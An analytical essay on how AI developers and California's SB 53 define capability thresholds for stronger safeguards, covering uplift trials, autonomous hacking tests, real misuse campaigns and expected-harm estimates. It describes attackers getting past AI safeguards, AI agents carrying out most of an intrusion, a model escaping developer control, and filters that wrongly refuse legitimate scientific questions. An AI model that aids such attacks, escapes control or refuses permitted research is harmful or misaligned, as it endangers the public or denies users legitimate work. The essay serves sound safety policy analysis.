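Anthropic doesn't have to stop when a model crosses the threshold. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold, an outside reviewer must see the full version.

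### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. One is a fixed historical standard, such as the tools of 2021, and the other, used to assess marginal risk, moves as other models improve. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

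Suppose 1 percent of novices would succeed at a dangerous task without AI. Six models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate by half. The developers have agreed to strengthen safeguards for any model that at least doubles the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Ratio to the previous best | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.3% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
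| Third | 3.4% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 5.1% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 7.6% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Sixth | 11.4% | 1.5 | 11.4 |

Every model from the second onward triggers the safeguards under a fixed baseline, but none does under a moving one, even though a thousand attempts would now produce 114 successes instead of 10. Whether the models came from one company or six, each developer could truthfully say that its latest release had increased the existing risk by only 50%.

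Marginal risk still matters when a developer decides how to handle the sixth model. If the fifth is freely available, perfect safeguards on the sixth would prevent only 38 of the 114 successes, because attackers would use the fifth instead. Perfect safeguards on a new model no better than the first would prevent none. A fixed baseline shows that the world has become more dangerous, but not how much one company can reduce that danger.

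A fixed baseline also gets harder to reconstruct over time. OpenAI's biology threshold assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021, but a trial run now can't fully recreate those conditions because the web contains papers and videos that didn't exist then. The internet-only group in the Active Site trial could use the 2025 web but not AI, which matches Google's baseline better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons differs from both because GPT-4 was already available that year. If the first model in the table were the best of 2023, the sixth would have a ratio of 7.6 under Anthropic's baseline and 11.4 under Google's.

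Most of these developers use both kinds of baseline, at different stages. They first assess whether a model is dangerous without safeguards, often against a fixed baseline. They then decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards is acceptable, and at this stage they consider rival models. Google, for example, first compares a model's abilities with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it may also consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

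The developers put some limits on this argument, which make risk creep more visible but don't prevent it. According to the Forum, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar system without comparable protections, but it must confirm that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the trust that elects most of the board. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose much the same risk.

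Meta seems to have moved towards a fixed baseline. In 2025 the Forum reported that Meta looked for outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. In version 2, Meta looks for outcomes that people could not achieve "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome can now count even if a rival's model already makes it possible.

### Claude Opus 4 and Astra

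When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger safeguards without ever concluding that the model had crossed the biology threshold. It could do this because, since October 2024, it had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The trial of written plans couldn't support such a case, because its groups were small and its uplift ratio was only just under the company's limit.

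The threshold at the time, as the Forum quotes it, compared what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic's participants had two days and only had to write a plan. The evidence was therefore far from what the threshold described, which is another reason it could raise a doubt but not settle it.

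Anthropic also had safeguards ready to switch on, including classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, which it had outlined seven months earlier. But it changed the accompanying security standard just before the standard took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that came into force on 14 May, eight days before the release, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that the biology threat came from many users getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that gets past the safeguards than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it about a week before it had to meet the requirement.

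OpenAI's decision on Astra also began with a danger it could not rule out, but OpenAI went further than Anthropic and concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI needed no comparison group because the threshold is about what the model can do alone, whereas Anthropic needed to know how well people would have done without Claude.

Outside evidence only partly supports OpenAI's rating. GPT-6 Astra reliably beat AISI's hardest range, but that is one simulated network, and the threshold refers to many well-protected real systems. The model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, which use real software and hardware. Both results came after the model was finished, and AISI published its result three months after the release. OpenAI's rating may therefore have been slightly early, which is much less harmful than being late.

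Neither decision kept a model from the public for long. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, and Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it announced the stronger safeguards. The thresholds set the conditions for release, so their value depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

### Whether real incidents count

None of the four developers has a capability threshold that depends on whether a real attack has happened or how much of it an AI did. The closest is one of Google's thresholds for AI research, which applies once a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. This threshold requires actual use, but by Google rather than by an attacker.

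Incidents matter more at the later stage, when a developer judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Google lists "the historical incidence and severity of related events" among the things it may consider, and Meta includes reported incidents involving comparable models. Meta also promises to update its published assessment if a model is involved in a major incident. Anthropic uses threat intelligence, the kind of work that uncovered GTG-1002, to keep checking whether people can get around its biology safeguards.

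Under Google's rule, a record of few or no incidents can justify weaker safeguards, just as a bad record can justify stronger ones. This makes sense for phishing, where a year without incidents would be very surprising. It makes much less sense for biological attacks, because a model that would lead to one catastrophe every ten years on average still has about a 90 percent chance of causing none in its first year.

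### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds, but it defines the catastrophic risks those thresholds must address. These are foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

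A contribution can be material without being expressed as a percentage. In the novice's version of the ten-step operation, the novice and the AI both contributed materially, and a court would not need to divide the credit between them. The phrase "material contribution" also does not clearly require that the harm would not have happened without the model.

"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, not how much difference it made. A specialist who gets an expert-level answer may have known it already, while a beginner may need only elementary help to get unstuck. But the law does contain a baseline, because it excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI that chatbots run on. A developer can therefore argue that the attacker could have found the same information in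 a textbook, but not that the attacker could have got it from a rival's chatbot.

For cyberattacks, the law instead tests for autonomy, requiring the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". GTG-1002's operators approved each phase of their campaign, sometimes with no more than "yes, continue", and it is unclear whether that would count as meaningful oversight. An attack in which a person directed every step would seem to fall outside this part of the definition, regardless of how much the AI helped or how large the damage was. Anthropic found that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in its September 2026 report.

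The definition also affects which incidents developers must report to the state. They must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, generally within 15 days, and these include harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A billion-dollar attack by a skilled criminal who closely supervised the AI might not qualify.

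## Which measure should trigger stronger safeguards

Under what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments," a developer must respond in a certain way if a model reaches a capability threshold. Researchers and developers disagree about what the threshold should measure. It could measure uplift, the model's own abilities, what attackers have already done with the model, or expected harm, estimated from all three.

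### Thresholds based on uplift

The argument for uplift is that safeguards can only prevent harm that the model would otherwise add. If people would have found the same dangerous answer with a search engine, blocking it protects nobody. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want regulators to base thresholds on uplift, for example by requiring a review of any model whose uplift ratio exceeds a fixed value.

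Vaccaro and colleagues also want safety trials to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should be large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. If it finds no significant difference, researchers should call the model safe only if the data rule out an effect of that size. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the size they choose. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the uplift ratio was 2.62. That rules out a fivefold effect, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, but not a doubling.

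Trials are also slow, so a threshold that relied only on them would often be based on models that attackers had stopped using. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that policymakers could get stuck "legislating yesterday's threat landscape". They propose using a formula to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is high. But researchers would have to fit the formula to past trials, and there are very few. Their survey lists nine published evaluations, four of which gave no data from which to calculate a ratio.

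For now, the schedule proposed in the post on METR's website seems more realistic, with large trials about twice a year and benchmarks in between. A developer might run a higher risk for a few months between trials, but the post describes this as tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time.

### Thresholds based on what the model can do

Testing a model by itself takes days instead of months and needs no volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between measuring the computing power used to train a model, which is easy but a poor guide to danger, and estimating the risk itself, which is closer to what matters but very hard to do.

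*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a capability threshold for hacking that every company could share. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice network, within a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. No model had done this before 2026. In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, which completed the network in 2 of 10 runs, as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it more often, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold. The proposed rule would have applied to both models.

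Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to keep the result from depending on one lucky run. But with the method they chose, a single success always meets this requirement, so the chance of triggering the rule depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries on average has an 18 percent chance of triggering it in 10 runs and an 87 percent chance in 100. The paper does at least require testers to fix the number of runs in advance.

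A model that gives people little help can also trigger a capability threshold. In the Amazon trial, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on whether the weapon was chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The model would have crossed a threshold set at expert-level instruction for all four weapon types, but it materially improved people's plans for only one.

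Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that an early warning is worth the risk of a false alarm. Their case is stronger for hacking, where an AI can carry out a whole intrusion, than for biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

### Thresholds based on real attacks

Nobody appears to have proposed a specific AI share, such as 80 percent of commands, as a threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic comes closest to an argument for one in its September 2026 account of misuse, where it writes that evaluations provide evidence of what a model can do but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use it to develop biological weapons. Real cases show who is looking for dangerous help, how they get past safeguards and how far they get.

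Real cases can also help developers anticipate what other attackers will do next. In November 2025, Anthropic described how GTG-1002 operated. By September 2026, it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. A developer that had treated the high AI share in one spying campaign as a trigger for stronger safeguards could have prepared for ordinary criminals months earlier. Real cases already influence safeguards in less formal ways. Guru and colleagues report that, after studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic began developing ways to detect attackers who let an AI run many steps of an operation by itself.

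This warning comes only after somebody has been attacked. A high AI share is also weak evidence of serious damage, since an AI can carry out most of an attack that does little harm. And developers have a reason not to look for incidents if finding one triggers costly requirements.

Under a one-way rule, incidents could trigger stronger safeguards, but a year with few reported incidents could never justify weaker ones. This would remove part of the problem. Developers would still have an incentive to monitor less, so the rule would work only if security firms or governments could also report incidents. Even then, it would be a poor rule for biology, where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

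### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should ultimately rest on expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack:

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

The harm a model adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. The other measures can all help estimate this difference. Time saved may increase the number of attempts, and uplift trials and capability tests help estimate the chance of success. The AI share isn't in the formula, although real attacks can provide evidence about every term.

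For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, and calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 67.9 billion. About 73 percent of this increase comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing and email fraud, so a threshold that covers only sophisticated attacks would miss most of the harm. To keep the increase below the 1 billion dollar limit they use, a developer's safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access.

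Most of these figures are the researchers' own guesses, which they call illustrative. The estimate for all cybercrime could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. The researchers argue that their conclusion about public access holds even at the lowest figure, which would put the added harm at about 13.6 billion dollars. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If defenders' AI prevented half of the added low-skilled crime, the total would fall to 43.1 billion dollars.

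The conclusion depends more on the limit than on any of these assumptions. California's law applies its 1 billion dollar limit to the damage from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total. One billion is 0.2 percent of 500 billion, so any product that increased cybercrime damage by 0.2 percent would reach the limit. A good translation app could plausibly do that by helping scammers write to people in other countries.

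In biology, the paper doesn't produce a usable figure, because almost no sophisticated attacks are on record from which to estimate any of the three terms. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people at 1 percent, and another puts it at one in 10,000. Their estimates of expected deaths are 10,000 and 100 a year. Twenty-five years without such an attack would hardly settle their disagreement, since even the first expert's estimate implies a 78 percent chance of that happening.

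An estimate this uncertain can't serve as a precise trigger, but making the estimate still has some value. Anyone who chooses a capability threshold is also guessing how many people will misuse the model and how much damage they will do. Writing those guesses down lets other people challenge them.

### Novices or specialists

A threshold based on uplift has to specify whose uplift counts. One argument for testing specialists is that they benefit first, because they already have practical skills and can spot a model's mistakes. If a developer waits until novices succeed in a trial, specialists may already have had dangerous help for a year or more.

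Past attackers have often had training. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army biodefence researcher. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists among its members. Its attempts at biological attacks failed, which suggests that even trained people have gaps an AI could fill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI agents can make specialised tools available to more people and also "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test far more designs.

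The case for basing the trigger on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 100 million people without training and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass deaths. That makes 100 such novices, but only a one in ten chance of a single such biologist. If AI raises each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.1 expected attacks. If it raises the biologist's chance from 10 to 40 percent, it adds 0.03, so novices account for about three times as much added risk. But if AI raises each novice's chance by only 0.01 points, a gain no affordable trial could distinguish from 0.1 points, biologists account for about three times as much.

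Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding specialists from the Amazon trial. The better one is that the test in most safety frameworks is whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The other is that specialists' existing ability would inflate the measured effect of the AI, which is unconvincing because a comparison group of specialists without AI would account for it. They also excluded complete beginners for most weapons, reasoning that they couldn't act on the AI's advice.

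The argument about timing seems stronger for a threshold meant to give a warning. A developer can respond to a result from specialists before novices catch up, but a result from novices would come too late to warn about specialists. Specialists are scarce and vary widely in skill, so researchers could have each one do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's results.

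### Amazon's threshold exceedance framework

Amazon's own threshold refers to "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised that wording for leaving open how much uplift is material. Gupta and colleagues supply an answer in the threshold exceedance framework behind their trial. It has five steps:

1. Recruit people with a little relevant training, generally at least one college course but no completed degree in the subject.
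2. Specify the attack they have to plan, including its stages and its intended scale.
3. Measure the *generative uplift*, by comparing plans written with AI from the start with plans written without it, and the *revisionist uplift*, by comparing people's original plans with their AI-assisted revisions.
4. Count the uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality shows a significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale in both comparisons.
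5. Check whether the AI gives expert-level instruction, whether it gives technical instructions at all, and whether the plans are likely enough to work.

A model exceeds the threshold only if it meets every criterion. Gupta and colleagues based their minimum levels for the likelihood of success on real plots. For example, the plotters used an agent in 23 of 89 known biological plots, so the minimum for delivering a biological weapon is 26 percent.

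| Weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (minimum) | Chance of mass casualties (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

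The framework improves on a simple test of statistical significance because it also requires a gain of a certain size. With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Separating the two kinds of uplift was also useful because, for at least one type of weapon, they changed significantly in opposite directions, which an average would have hidden.

The framework assumes that experts can judge whether a plan would work without anyone trying it, and that a change of a tenth of the scale matters equally at the top and the bottom. Using past plots to set the minimum levels also has an odd effect. Because radiological plotters have failed more often, a 7 percent chance of delivery is just high enough to count for a radiological weapon but far too low for a biological one.

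The criteria also make a false alarm less likely but increase the chance of missing a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite trade-off. If a real gain has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the two comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, it has only a 64 percent chance of passing both. Gupta and colleagues also apply a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks.

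Despite its name, the framework doesn't estimate how likely it is that the true uplift exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points out of 100, and AI raises the average mark by 8 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 20. The gain is neither statistically significant nor large enough, so the model passes. Yet if the data are the only evidence, the true gain has roughly a 37 percent chance of being at least 10 points.

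A developer could base its threshold on that probability instead. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar threshold for biology, to be applied once experts have estimated the uplift at each stage of an attack. It would be met if at least a tenth of simulated scenarios showed, for example, a doubling of the overall chance of success, provided the gains came at the stages that now hold attackers back. The pooled analysis of the Active Site trial implies roughly a 14 percent chance that AI at least doubles success on a new task. A rule based only on this probability, with a threshold of 10 percent, would have triggered safeguards even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

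### One model under four thresholds

Suppose a developer has the following evidence about a new model's use in hacking. In logs from real intrusions, an earlier version of the model issued 90 percent of the commands. Attackers finish in 15 percent less time with the new model. In a trial with novices, the uplift ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3. The model failed all ten attempts to take over a practice network by itself.

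To estimate expected harm, suppose that without the model there would be 1,000 attempts a year, and that 5 percent would succeed, each costing victims a million dollars, for a total of 50 million. If attackers use the time they save to make more attempts, and the uplift ratio is 1.1, the model adds about 15 million dollars of harm. But the ratio could be as high as 3 and can't be below zero, so its average over the plausible values is higher, at about 1.25. On average, the model adds about 24 million dollars of harm.

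| Measure | Result | Threshold | Does the evidence show danger? | Does it rule danger out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio for novices | 1.1 (0.4 to 3) | 2 | No | No |
| Success rate alone | 0 of 10 | 10% | No | No |
| AI share of commands | 90% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Added harm per year | $24 million on average | $20 million | Yes, narrowly | No |

For this model, the burden of proof matters more than the choice of measure. A developer that waits for evidence of danger would strengthen its safeguards under only the last two of the four thresholds. A developer that has to rule danger out would strengthen them under all four, because even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 percent.

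The high AI share could still be a false alarm. If the attackers in the logs were experts, the model may have saved them only a little time on work they would have done anyway. If they were beginners, the logs may be a better warning than the trial, because the trial's participants may have had less time or motivation. The developer would need to find out how skilled the attackers were before deciding how much weight to give the 90 percent figure.

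### Acting too late or restricting useful work

How certain a developer needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the value of the useful work they would block. Safeguards are worthwhile if

$$p \times L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose safeguards would block work worth 100 million dollars. If they would prevent 10 billion dollars of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. If they would prevent only 200 million dollars of harm, that probability has to be above 50 percent. In the example above, there was roughly a 12 percent chance that the model at least doubled novices' success, which would be enough to justify the safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

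Biological weapons are closer to the first case and everyday cybercrime to the second, although an attack on a power grid or a hospital system could be closer to the first. Cybercrime is also frequent enough for a developer to notice a mistake and correct it, while a correction made after a biological attack may come too late to matter.

Restrictions in biology still hinder legitimate research, including some work on vaccines. Anthropic writes that its safeguards on older models mostly aimed to keep novices away from known weapons. It can no longer be sure that its newest models are too weak to help sophisticated users, so it now restricts a wide range of research questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

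Restrictions on AI help with hacking can increase the harm they are meant to prevent, because defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws. One solution is to give verified defenders more access than the public. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that does this for tasks common to attackers and defenders. Such access makes a false alarm less harmful, so a developer can set a lower threshold for stronger safeguards.

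Verification is less reassuring in biology. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and checking their credentials would not have revealed what the research was for. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

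Building safeguards early, as the post on METR's website recommends, would also give a company time to find and fix cases where its filters wrongly refuse scientific questions. A company that waits until a trial shows danger would have to choose between releasing the model with barely tested filters and delaying it.
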